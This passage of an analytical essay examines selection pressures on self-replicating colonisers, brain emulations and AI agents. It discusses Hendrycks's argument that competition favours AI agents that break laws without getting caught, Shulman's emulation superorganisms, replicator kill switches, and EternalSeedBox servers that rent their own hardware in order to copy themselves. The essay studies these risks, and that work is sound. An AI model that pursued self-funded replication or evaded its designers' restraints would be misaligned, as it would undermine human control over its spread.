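Ten years later, Hanson gave more attention to colonists who stay behind in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. In his scenario, colonists can keep a star once they have developed it, but they can't reserve one in advance.

Hanson also asks when colonists could still agree to expand slowly. While the region around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the agreement. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, it can no longer catch a group with a head start. To prevent a race after that, some authority would have to make sure beforehand that all colonists wanted the same thing, and that their descendants continued to want it. He imagines a central government that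 maintains this uniformity for a million years.

Smaller groups might still cooperate. Neighbouring colonists and their descendants could avoid sending seeds to the same oasis and could keep outsiders away. Hanson calls such a group's path through space a "thread". Groups that succeeded at this would waste less on internal competition, so their threads would slowly take over more of the front.

In the 1998 model, colonists left at an oasis usually want to move on as soon as possible, but in the later essay, a few may give up the race and settle. Settling takes only a tiny fraction of a colony's resources, so selection at the front works against it only weakly. The settlers can develop the oasis, repel later arrivals and spread to empty oases nearby. Long after the wave has passed, the region may therefore be full of people or machines whose aims have little to do with speed. Hanson thinks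 those aims could be fairly arbitrary, because the race hardly selects among them.

He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. That is a modest claim, and much of the argument depends on the assumptions about defence and unchanging technology.

### Racing first and computing later

Colonists who want the stars for something other than speed, such as computing or supporting happy lives, can also plan from the start to put expansion first. They expand as fast as they can, exactly as pure expanders do, until they have taken the most distant stars within reach, and only then turn to their own ends.

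The difference is that their seeds carry extra instructions. A probe that can navigate between galaxies and build industry at its destination already needs an enormous store of information, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions about what to do afterwards might add a billionth to this, or even less if they only tell the colony to obey messages that arrive later. Memory is itself only a small part of the probe, so the instructions might slow the whole expansion by one part in a trillion. While pure expanders travelled ten billion light-years, patient colonisers would travel

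10,000,000,000 × (1 − 10⁻¹²) = 9,999,999,999.99 light-years

They would be 0.01 light-years behind, so at near the speed of light they would arrive less than four days late. A slightly longer route between two stars would delay them more.

Any penalty would eventually matter if space were unlimited, but one part in a trillion is too small to decide the race within the distance probes can reach. Patient colonisers would have to travel 200 trillion light-years to fall 200 light-years behind, which is one hop in the example above. The universe is expanding, and sufficiently distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the limit for probes at 99 percent of light speed at about 13 billion light-years, measured in today's distances.

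The figure of one part in a trillion is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were much too low. Patient colonisers would have to be slower by one part in 50 million to fall one 200-light-year hop behind over ten billion light-years. They would fall behind much sooner if they started spending their resources during the race. In the example, a colony that kept half its resources for itself would launch half as many seeds, and its lineage would be 2.2 percent slower. That lineage would be 2,200 light-years behind by the time the leaders had crossed 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy.

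Patient colonisers also have an advantage at the end of the race. Half of a sphere's volume lies in the outer 21 percent of its radius, so many of the last colonies would have few empty stars ahead of them. Pure expanders would still use up their resources for a tiny chance of reaching one more star, while patient colonisers could stop expanding and use those resources for other things.

### What the plan requires

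The plan takes foresight and self-control. It is probably easier to build a machine that will wait billions of years than to find a person who will, but the machine's descendants have to wait too. If each hop covers 200 light-years, a lineage that travels ten billion light-years goes through 50 million generations.

Colonists also need attack and defence to leave them some resources for computing. Sandberg and colleagues expect defenders to have an advantage, because moving weapons between stars takes a lot of resources. However, attackers with time to call for reinforcements can draw on a growing region of space, so a single point deep inside someone's territory may still be vulnerable. Two mature civilisations that meet would be about equally strong. A defender might deter an invasion by threatening to destroy whatever the invader wanted, or might use its resources quickly so that there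 was less to steal.

Colonists who want to create happy lives can leave that until later, but colonists who also want to avoid causing suffering have to take care during the expansion. They may refuse to run useful programs that might suffer. Before they meet anyone, they need to think about how to avoid terrible conflicts, and they have more to lose if their descendants' values change. They may also doubt whether they should expand at all. Pure expanders have none of these worries, and neither do colonists who care only about how much happiness they eventually create. The race may therefore select against caution about suffering even if it barely affects other aims.

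How much this matters depends on whether the caution causes a single delay or a lasting reduction in speed. Suppose two groups start d light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, but one starts D years late. If D is less than d, the late group's share of the distant stars is about

(1 − D/d)/2

If two rival groups start 10 light-years apart, a delay of one year reduces the late group's share from 50 to 45 percent, and a delay of five years reduces it to 25 percent. A ten-year delay gives the other group time to reach the late group's home. But if they start a million light-years apart, a century of careful thought barely reduces the late group's share. A single delay is therefore most dangerous when the rivals live on the same planet.

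Precautions that every colony has to take slow the expansion more. If they lowered the growth rate of each colony in the example by 1 percent, the wave would be 0.4 percent slower, and its front would be 430 light-years behind when the leaders had crossed the galaxy. Nobody knows how much precautions would slow a real expansion. Some might not slow it at all, and cautious groups could bargain with others before anyone launched. The argument is a good reason to expect selection against some values, but it provides no estimate of how strong that selection would be.

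### Keeping the copies the same

Once the race is over, selection favours any colony that has lost its instructions to stop copying and start computing, as it did among the copying machines. Patient colonisers therefore need to copy those instructions accurately until the race ends.

Digital copying makes this much easier for machines than for living things. A machine can store several copies of each bit, compare them, and keep the majority value. In the table below, each seed carries one exabyte of information, and each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. The last column gives the number of errors in one lineage over 50 million generations, if the faults are independent.

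| Copies compared | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected errors in the lineage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | about 0.00000001 |

The number of lineages would be huge, but each extra pair of copies used in majority voting cuts the error rate by a factor of several hundred million. Existing error-correcting codes also need much less extra storage than majority voting. Random copying errors are therefore probably manageable.

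Voting does not correct faults that affect every copy at once, or mistakes in the original design. It also does not stop colonists from changing their instructions on purpose, as intelligent machines might after learning something new. It cannot remove differences that existed at launch either, so if some of the first colonists are pure expanders, accurate copying will preserve their aims too.

Engineers face a smaller version of the problem with self-replicating machines on the Moon. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben consider a machine that would print motors and vacuum-tube computers from lunar materials. If each machine made two copies per generation, there would be about 1.6 million machines after thirteen generations. Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection so that no single failure lets the machines multiply or evolve without control.

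Two layers use scarce ingredients as kill switches. The machines need sodium and chlorine, which are rare on the Moon, so Earth would supply them as salt and could stop at any time. They also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from a central supply near the lunar south pole. Both layers deliberately rely on what designers of space factories call vitamin parts. The salt switch would not work on Mars, and the central supply could become a bottleneck as the population grew. Neither would stop interstellar probes, which must be able to copy themselves far from home.

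Other layers limit what the machines can become. The connections in their neural networks would be fixed to prevent learning during operation, although each network may first need some adjustment because of slight differences in manufacture. Machines could receive messages but not send any to each other, which would prevent them from pooling computing power. A counter could limit the number of generations, much as human cells can divide only so many times. Error-correcting codes would protect the description that each machine passes on.

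Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft engineers routinely achieve one error in a billion bits and would like one in a million billion. The description of NASA's 1980 lunar factory was 272 billion bits long, so a copy would contain about 272 errors at the routine rate, but only about one copy in 3,700 would contain any at the target rate. Even at the target rate, more than 400 of 1.6 million machines would have altered descriptions, though most of the alterations would probably be harmless or stop the machine from working.

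The surest protection would be to let a single factory build every machine, so that none could copy itself. Ellery and Eiben reject this as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. They also suggest an encoding so fragile that every mutation prevents further copying, but they have not worked it out. They admit that their codes may only slow evolution, and warn that partial control can be more dangerous than none because it gives a false sense of security.

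### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that colonists who have finished expanding should wait to compute, perhaps for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason why we see no aliens. Early civilisations may already have claimed large regions and become dormant.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

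k·T·ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. In principle, a computer can avoid most of this cost by working reversibly, so that it never discards information. But it still has to correct errors and clear memory, and both involve erasing bits. A civilisation with a fixed supply of energy can therefore erase more bits when its surroundings are colder.

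The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 kelvin, or K) and cools as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by the expansion. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is today. On this basis, the mass of the Earth, fully converted to energy, could then power more computing than the observable universe could today.

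Waiting brings no further gain once the cooling stops, so the civilisation, unlike the owner without a deadline, does not put off computing for ever.

In practice the gain would be far below 10³⁰, because a computer gets hotter the faster it works. Sandberg and colleagues consider three ways of using the mass of a supercluster, a large group of galaxies. The table compares each with computing at 3 K.

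| Plan | Working temperature | Gain over 3 K | Bits erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish in 10³³ years, before ordinary matter may decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | about 400,000 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Run at the "more realistic" temperature | 10⁻⁸ K | about 300 million | about 10⁹³ |
| Run near the coldest possible temperature | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹¹⁵ |

For the first plan, Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures, but their own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰. The second plan would take 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years, so it works only if matter lasts that long. The third would require the computer to pause for 100 quadrillion years after every erasure. A gain of 400,000 would still justify the wait if the rest of the argument were right.

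The wait also requires good coordination. Members of the civilisation who started early would use up resources that could have done far more later. Invaders and younger civilisations might do the same. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving machines on guard, which might, for example, stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes. A dormant civilisation might also interfere with natural processes that waste matter, and astronomers could look for signs of this. It would have little reason to put out the stars, since fusion turns less than a tenth of a percent of a star's mass into radiation.

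### Why waiting may gain nothing

The argument depends on where the computer puts the disorder from its memory. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the computer can put it into anything that is not yet maximally disordered, so it does not have to heat the background radiation.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, and use the engine to clear the computer's memory by moving the disorder into the cold object. This can continue until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

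(S_max − S)/ln 2

where S is the objects' total entropy at the start, a measure of disorder given here in units of k, and S_max is the highest entropy they can reach with the same energy. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula. The civilisation gets the same number of erasures today as it would in a trillion years.

Today's universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. A civilisation can use them carefully now without reducing what it can gain from the cold later. It loses something only if it lets heat escape into the background too soon. Sandberg and colleagues assumed in effect that a civilisation's stores could supply energy but not absorb disorder.

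Waiting becomes worthwhile only when everything within reach is at one temperature and the background is the only colder thing left. Bennett and colleagues calculate that an object at temperature T_R can then pay for

[H/(k·ln 2)]·[T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

erasures, where T is the temperature of the background and H is the object's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. If the two start out equal and the background then becomes ten times colder, a civilisation that has waited gets 6.7 units of H/(k·ln 2). One that used each 1 percent fall as it came would get about 0.01 units in total, because tiny temperature differences yield almost no work.

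A civilisation can put off even this stage by building a large insulated box, trapping some of the background radiation inside, and using the box as another cold object. The civilisation keeps control of any heat and disorder it puts into the box. It can keep building boxes as long as it finds matter for them, so it has no reason to wait until it has taken and used up everything within reach.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is a reason to expand sooner, because even cold, inert matter becomes valuable as insulation. They agree with Sandberg and colleagues that a civilisation should take control of matter early, but see no benefit in leaving it idle afterwards. In their calculation, they treat the background radiation as an unlimited store and ignore how thinly it will eventually spread. They say a more realistic model might remove the reason to wait even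 at the very end.

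## Copyable workers and the price of hardware

A probe that copies itself builds a new machine each time, so its population can do more work after every generation. But when copies of a program share a processor, they only divide its computing time. If a program doubled its numbers every minute on one processor, there would be 1,024 copies after ten minutes, and each would take about six weeks to do what one copy running alone could do in an hour.

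New hosts come from factories that need metal, energy and chips. If hosts multiplied as fast as Binder's fully automated economy, which doubles about once a year, the work a given program could do would double at the same rate, whether the program took a second or a day to copy. Replicators of this kind therefore compete for hosts, electricity and the income to pay for both.

Copying can still get more work out of the same hardware by changing what runs on it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers programs that imitate particular human brains. An owner could save such a program when it was rested and concentrating well, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. But the gain comes only once, and after that, doing more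 work again requires more hardware.

### Why wages fall to the rent

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages if workers could be copied like software. He imagined that scientists would learn to scan a brain and run a model of it on a computer before anyone could program human-level intelligence directly. He called such a model an upload, and later an em, short for emulation.

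His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having copies, so she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that level, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and pay off the loan from its earnings.

The same offer keeps making sense until wages fall to her minimum. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, copies of the few who agreed would take over the profession, unless those few could conspire to keep wages high. The argument doesn't need willing workers if a program's owner decides when to copy it, because the owner gains from another copy whenever it earns more than the cost of its host.

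Suppose N workers do a certain job, each on one host, and each earns 1,000/√N dollars a day. The wage falls as N rises because employers fill the most valuable positions first. A host costs $10 a day, including electricity. With 100 workers the wage is $100, so another copy brings in $90 a day more than its rent. Copying stops being profitable when

1,000/√N = 10

which gives 10,000 workers. If owners overshot and made 22,500, each would earn $6.67 and cost $10.

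If the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, total output is 2,000·√N dollars a day. Workers receive half of it in wages, from which they or their owners pay for the hosts. The other half goes to the owners of land, buildings and whatever else the work requires.

| Workers | Daily wage | Total output | Cost of hosts | Wages left after rent | Income of other owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
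| 100 | $100 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| 2,500 | $20 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Output rises tenfold from the first row to the last, while each worker's surplus falls from $90 to zero. Output minus the cost of hosts is also highest at 10,000 workers, so the last few thousand copies do add value, but that value goes to other people.

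If only 2,500 hosts exist, owners of programs will bid up the rent until it reaches the wage of $20. Shulman describes this process, in which the price of hardware rises to meet falling wages. If hosts still cost $10 a day to build and run, their owners earn a profit of $10 a day on each one, which gives them a reason to build more. The wage therefore determines the rent only until factories catch up, after which the cost of making hosts determines both.

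Pascual Restrepo applies similar reasoning to AI in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, human wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. That computing power is valued at what it could earn in its best alternative use. A person whose job could be done on one host can therefore earn $300 a day if hosts are scarce enough to rent for that much, however little they cost to make. Copyable workers make human wages low only if hosts are also cheap to rent.

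### Training, skill and speed

Wages also have to cover training. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson added two items to the rent: the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. If a lawyer's training costs a million dollars and stays useful for 1,000 days, each copy needs an extra ten cents a day to pay for it if there are 10,000 copies, but an extra $100 a day if there are ten. Wages should therefore stay well above the rent in jobs that need long training and few workers.

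Wages should not stay high for skilled workers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which Bryan Caplan quotes at length in a review on Econlib, points out that the most skilled ems (brain emulations) can be as numerous as any others. An employer who now hires few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors. The same passage bases its prediction of low wages on the assumptions that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

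The rent depends on both the number of workers and how fast they think. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, another review of the book, notes that faster ems have to pay more. An owner with 100 hosts could run 100 lawyers at normal speed or, if the work can be spread across processors, one lawyer at 100 times that speed, who would finish an urgent contract sooner.

Upkeep could eventually cost very little. In 1994, Hanson described a hypothetical upload with a body seven millimetres tall, built from molecular-scale mechanical computers, that would think about 260 times as fast as a person and use about 16 watts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about four cents a day, and each day it could do 260 days' work. Nobody can build such hardware, so the figure can't be used to estimate actual rents, but it illustrates how far below a human living wage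 the rent might fall.

### Who gains

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected the gains to go to owners of real estate and of businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines. Others would need to own some of these assets to share in the growth.

Suppose the 100 workers in the first row of the table are people, who need no hosts, and each owns an equal share of the land and other assets. Each earns $100 a day in wages and $100 from assets. After 9,900 copies join them, each person's wage falls to $10, but their income from assets rises to $1,000. A person with no assets would drop from $100 a day to $10, and someone with a tenth of an equal share would break even. In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify by investing in mutual funds or real estate, or by selling part of their future wages.

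Machines may also raise human wages for a time. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which expensive computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. The computers make the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages rise. Later they take over most jobs and wages can fall, so early wage growth is poor evidence against a later decline.

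Caplan considered the extreme case in an economics exam question, which he discussed on Econlib (2013). If copies cost nothing, wages fall to zero, output soars, and owners of land, capital and other assets receive all of it. People with only their labour to sell would starve without charity or redistribution.

A government could redistribute the gains by taxing copies. In the example, a tax of $10 a day on each copy doubles the cost of running one, so copying stops at 2,500 workers, of whom 100 are people. The tax on the other 2,400 raises $24,000 a day, or $240 for each person. Somebody with no assets would then have $260 a day, including the $20 wage, compared with $100 before the copies arrived. But the tax halves both output and the other owners' income compared with untaxed copying. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them because total wealth would still grow faster than it would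 without any copies. He also noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

### What competition does to values

Uploads differ in the lowest wage they would accept. If most lawyers want at least $20 a day, copying slows at 2,500 workers, but one upload willing to accept $10 can supply another 7,500 workers by copying itself, which pushes the wage down for everyone. Hanson expected the uploads with the most extreme values to dominate quickly, especially because lenders would look for borrowers who needed little to live on.

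Hanson expected that, over many generations, this selection would favour lineages with the highest long-term return on everything they invest in, including new copies, skills and leisure. Uploads who made copies for pleasure would be more numerous for a while, but their copies could not earn enough to cover their costs. Leisure would survive if it made workers productive enough to cover its cost, which is the same condition that any payload has to meet. Dislike of deletion might not survive, because a lineage that refused to make a copy with a good chance of going broke would miss some profitable risks.

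The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Agents that spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake lose ground to agents that spend everything on growth. In Shulman's summary, competition could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future.

How soon this would matter depends on the pace of growth. According to Reason's review, Hanson's baseline economy at least doubles every month, while today's doubles about every 15 years. If a lineage spends 10 percent of its income on things it values, its size relative to pure growers halves after ten doublings, which take ten months in the em economy and 150 years in ours.

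The lineage has still grown 512-fold, while the others have grown 1,024-fold. The danger is greater for agents that live on wages. Suppose a new lineage does 5 percent more work per host and copies itself until the pay for each unit of work falls from $10 to $9.52. The new copies can still pay $10 a day for a host, but the old ones earn 48 cents too little to stay running. An agent with enough assets avoids this cutoff because it can spend part of its return every year and still grow richer, provided that others respect its property. Caplan reports on Econlib that he and Hanson agreed on a future of this kind, where humans live well above subsistence and far more numerous machines earn only their upkeep.

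That future depends on the machines leaving humans' property alone. Hanson thought they probably would if they were well integrated into society, noting that short people do not rise up and kill tall people. But the machines, unlike short people, would own nearly everything and run the courts. Bostrom's argument leaves room for people with other aims to survive in comfort, but with a shrinking share of the world's resources and less and less say in its rules.

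### Copies that act as one

The wage falls because each copy or owner ignores how making another copy affects everyone else's earnings. Copies that share goals need not ignore this. If one family did the whole job in the example, it would have the most left after rent, $25,000 a day, if it stopped at 2,500 copies, and it would have nothing left at 10,000. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families might decide centrally how many copies to make.

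Restraint fails if outsiders can do the same work, because anyone willing to accept $19 would undercut the family. It can succeed if the family has an advantage over them. Suppose better training lets each of its copies do as much as 1.5 ordinary workers. A day's ordinary work then costs rivals $10 and the family $6.67. The family can keep rivals out by using 6,667 copies to supply 10,000 days' work at just under $10 each, which makes it a profit of about $33,000 a day. If its members copied themselves freely, the price would fall to $6.67 and the profit would disappear.

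Shulman argues that this ability could help groups of copies dominate. He calls these groups superorganisms. Their members are related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member would work for a short time and then accept deletion, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would replace it. Frequent replacement would keep the copies' values from drifting apart. The group could also test thousands of training methods on different copies and keep only the best results. Self-interested emulations would resist deletion, so they could not use these methods as freely.

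Such a superorganism competes as a group rather than as individual copies. It could even accept a war that destroyed 90 percent of its members, because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and quickly replace them. Shared goals remove the pressure to copy only within a group, since two superorganisms would still compete with each other.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that sharing values requires large sacrifices. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single saved state must therefore use the copy that is best on average, which may be worse at each job than a specialist. He also thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its host.

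The pricing example supports Hanson to some extent. A company with a patent or copyright on the better lawyer could limit the number of copies and earn the same $33,000, whatever the copies thought of one another. Shared goals matter more where the law is weak. Shulman expects strong incentives for piracy, because businesses spend much more on labour than on software, and a pirate who obtained one copy could make thousands more. Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would find it a little easier to work together, but sees no reason for this to produce civilisation-wide groups.

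### Selection among products

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the selection argument to AI systems that companies design and sell. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: systems must vary, later systems must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. Systems can meet these conditions without copying themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome spread because people chose to install it, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

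Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI agents with weak restraints. A company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its own not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies will imitate it. He calls such agents selfish because of how they spread, without assuming they intend anything. Appearing useful can help an agent spread as much as being useful.

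One reply is that designers decide what AI systems are like, and can correct them. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of evolution, has room for both effects. For a trait whose average value is z̄, the change from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

where w is the number of successors a system has, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between a system and its successors. The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures changes made between generations, and this is where designers can act.

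Suppose half of all agents are strict and half are lax, and each strict agent has two successors while each lax agent has three. Selection alone raises the lax share from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. If designers convert one in six of the lax agents' successors into strict ones, the share stays at 50 percent. If they convert one in three, lax agents gradually disappear. Designers can therefore overcome selection, but only if they convert enough successors in every generation to cancel the lax agents' advantage.

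This would be easy in a scenario that Hendrycks describes but considers highly improbable, where one laboratory finds the best method, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and has trustworthy researchers who make every system safe. With several competing laboratories, selection also acts on the designers, because a company that corrects its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't.

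Almost any product that companies improve and imitate meets Hendrycks's three conditions, including products that have become safer over time, so the conditions alone are little help in predicting the outcome. That depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. Hendrycks gives good reasons to worry that they will reward the wrong things, but how large an advantage lax agents would have is an empirical question.

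### Taking the pressure off

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a past example. Early farmers were less well fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

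Assadi says a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. Bostrom calls a single decision-making power at the highest level a "singleton". A singleton, which could be a world government, could ban or tax whatever gives pure growers their advantage.

Partial agreements would be hard to enforce. Hanson warned that if one country banned uploads, they would appear elsewhere, and that modest enforcement against cheap robots would restrict them only modestly, because the profits would support a black market. But Shulman thinks copyable minds could make enforcement easier. A government could assign a trusted copy to watch each resident, and rival states could send joint inspection teams whose members are later reset to an earlier saved state, so that they take no secrets home. He acknowledges that the same methods could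 protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship.

A group that nobody can conquer can ignore its rivals' growth, but a defensive advantage lasts less time when rivals grow fast. Assume that an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, and that the two start out equal but only the attacker grows. An attacker that doubles every 15 years needs about 50 years to reach that point, while one that doubles every month needs a little over three months. A group that wanted to stop growing would need defences that still worked against a rival thousands or millions of times larger.

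The present looks less competitive than these arguments suggest. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although relaxing the rules would probably help them compete. He links this freedom to make less competitive choices to two conditions that may not last. People now have far more than they need to survive, which could change if wealth stops growing and population does not. Technology also changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. AI might help people preserve their choices, because an AI system could use error correction to keep its goals and return to an earlier version if they changed.

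Assadi shows how to set a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, though he does not offer a probability himself. Suppose someone gives world government a 50 percent chance, strong coordination a 40 percent chance if there is no world government, and a strong advantage for defenders a 30 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. This is a lower limit only if competition is certain to decide the outcome when all three are missing.

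## AI agents that need computers for their copies

Programmers have written software that rents computers for its own copies. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server is meant to earn Bitcoin, pay its own rent and use any surplus to rent another server, which then does the same. A person starts only the first one. The servers follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so their budget is easy to trace.

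### What a copy costs

To copy itself, a server rents a new machine from a hosting company for 30 days, logs in and installs the software. It creates a Bitcoin wallet for the new server, gives it a list of about three million videos and sends it some starting money. The new server then downloads videos until its disk is nearly full.

The software comes from a public repository, not from the parent, and every server checks the repository for changes once a minute. Anyone who can edit the repository can therefore change or stop the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this as a risk because an intruder could do the same, and they plan to let users vote on changes instead.

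A server with 400 gigabytes of storage costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day. Every twelve hours, the server calculates how many days of rent its money would cover. Launching a copy costs little more than the copy's first month's rent, but the server must still have a reserve after paying for it. This reserve is 60 days' rent multiplied by one plus the server's "caution", a number that starts at 0.5, so it is usually 90 days' rent.

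The child inherits 40 percent of the Bitcoin the parent has left after paying for the new machine. Suppose a parent has enough money to run for 200 days, including 30 days already paid for. It spends 30 days' worth of Bitcoin on the child's first month, which leaves 140, and sends the child 56. The parent can then run for 114 days and the child for 86. With the usual reserve, a server cannot launch a copy until it has 160 days' worth of money, or about €520.

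A server with less than two days of rent left gives its Bitcoin to the richest server it can find, whereas Google's Z80 programs stole from one another. The server shuts down when its lease runs out.

### What the fleet did

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the software on one workstation, with a private version of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the hosting company. A simulated day took about 22 seconds, so the longer of their two runs covered 510 days in about three hours. This tested the software realistically, but without customers or rented machines. They call EternalSeedBox the first self-replicating agent to acquire hardware through a commercial market, but a simulated market can't establish that.

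In one run, the first server received €10,000 and no money after that. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one closed on day 153. The money was enough to rent one server for 3,061 days, and the 33 servers together ran for the same total, an average of 93 days each. Copying therefore provided the same amount of service in five months instead of more than eight years.

In the other run, an artificial source paid the servers. Dogariu and Pouwelse set the payments at up to ten times the rent, partly because their private network lost about half the payments. The fleet grew from one server to about 70 in 60 days, doubling roughly every ten days. The workstation could not handle many more servers, so the source stopped paying when the fleet reached 60 and resumed when it fell to 40. The fleet then varied between about 40 and 80 servers until the workstation crashed. By then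 it had launched 268 servers and lost 190.

The total payout rose with the number of servers, so new servers never took income from old ones. The run therefore shows that the software can keep copying itself when money is plentiful, but not that anyone would pay for its service. Storage on the fleet costs €241 per terabyte each month, about ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect customers to be people who want material other services won't carry. Even these customers have little reason to pay once they have downloaded a file, a problem Dogariu and Pouwelse leave for later.

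Caution was the only setting that could change from parent to child. Each child inherited its parent's value with a small random change, biased towards 0.5. While the servers had income, the less cautious half launched copies about 50 percent faster than the more cautious half. When income stopped, the more cautious servers closed slightly more often than the others, despite their larger reserves. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, probably because income always resumed before reserves mattered much. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run. Also, at day 450 the most cautious of three groups made up 43 percent of the fleet, and the least cautious made up 40 percent.

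### Income, rent and growth

A simple budget shows how fast such a population can grow. If a copy earns e a month, pays rent h, and needs c to launch another copy, and if it spends everything left after rent on copying, the growth rate is

r = (e − h)/c

Suppose a copy earns $60 a month, pays $40 in rent and needs $40 to launch another copy. The $20 left after rent covers half the launch cost, so the growth rate r is 0.5 a month and the population doubles in about 1.4 months. If the copies can spend their income only at the end of each month, the population grows by half each month and doubles in about 1.7 months. If each copy earns only $40, nothing is left after rent and the population stops growing, however quickly the software can copy itself.

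These agents can't give up computing entirely in favour of copying, because they need paid work to afford copies. A variant that only copied itself would shut down when it ran out of money for rent. Unpaid computing, however, slows growth by more than its share of income suggests. If a copy spends $6 a month on it, a tenth of its income, the surplus falls from $20 to $14 and the growth rate falls by 30 percent. The share s in the s/(1 − s) condition is a share of the surplus, so s is 0.3 and this computing would have to raise growth by 43 percent to make up for the loss.

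Income per copy falls when copies compete for the same customers. Suppose customers spend $6,000 a month in total, and each copy can do at most $60 of work a month. Up to 100 copies can each earn the full $60, but any larger number has to share the $6,000.

| Copies | Monthly income of each | Left after rent | Growth rate per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 100 | $60 | $20 | 50% |
| 120 | $50 | $10 | 25% |
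| 150 | $40 | $0 | 0 |
| 200 | $30 | −$10 | Negative |

The population starts from one copy and reaches 100 in about nine months. It grows to 132 a month later and 143 a month after that, then levels off at 150.

The final population is total spending divided by rent, so it doesn't depend on the launch cost. Halving the launch cost to $20 lets the early population double in three weeks and reach the limit sooner, but the limit is still 150. Halving the rent to $20 raises the limit to 300.

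Like the upload family, an owner who controlled the whole population would limit its numbers, stopping at 100 copies to save the $2,000 a month in rent that another 50 would cost. Without such a limit, the surplus disappears, and a copy that does even a dollar's worth of unpaid computing a month can't cover its rent.

### Finding a computer and keeping it

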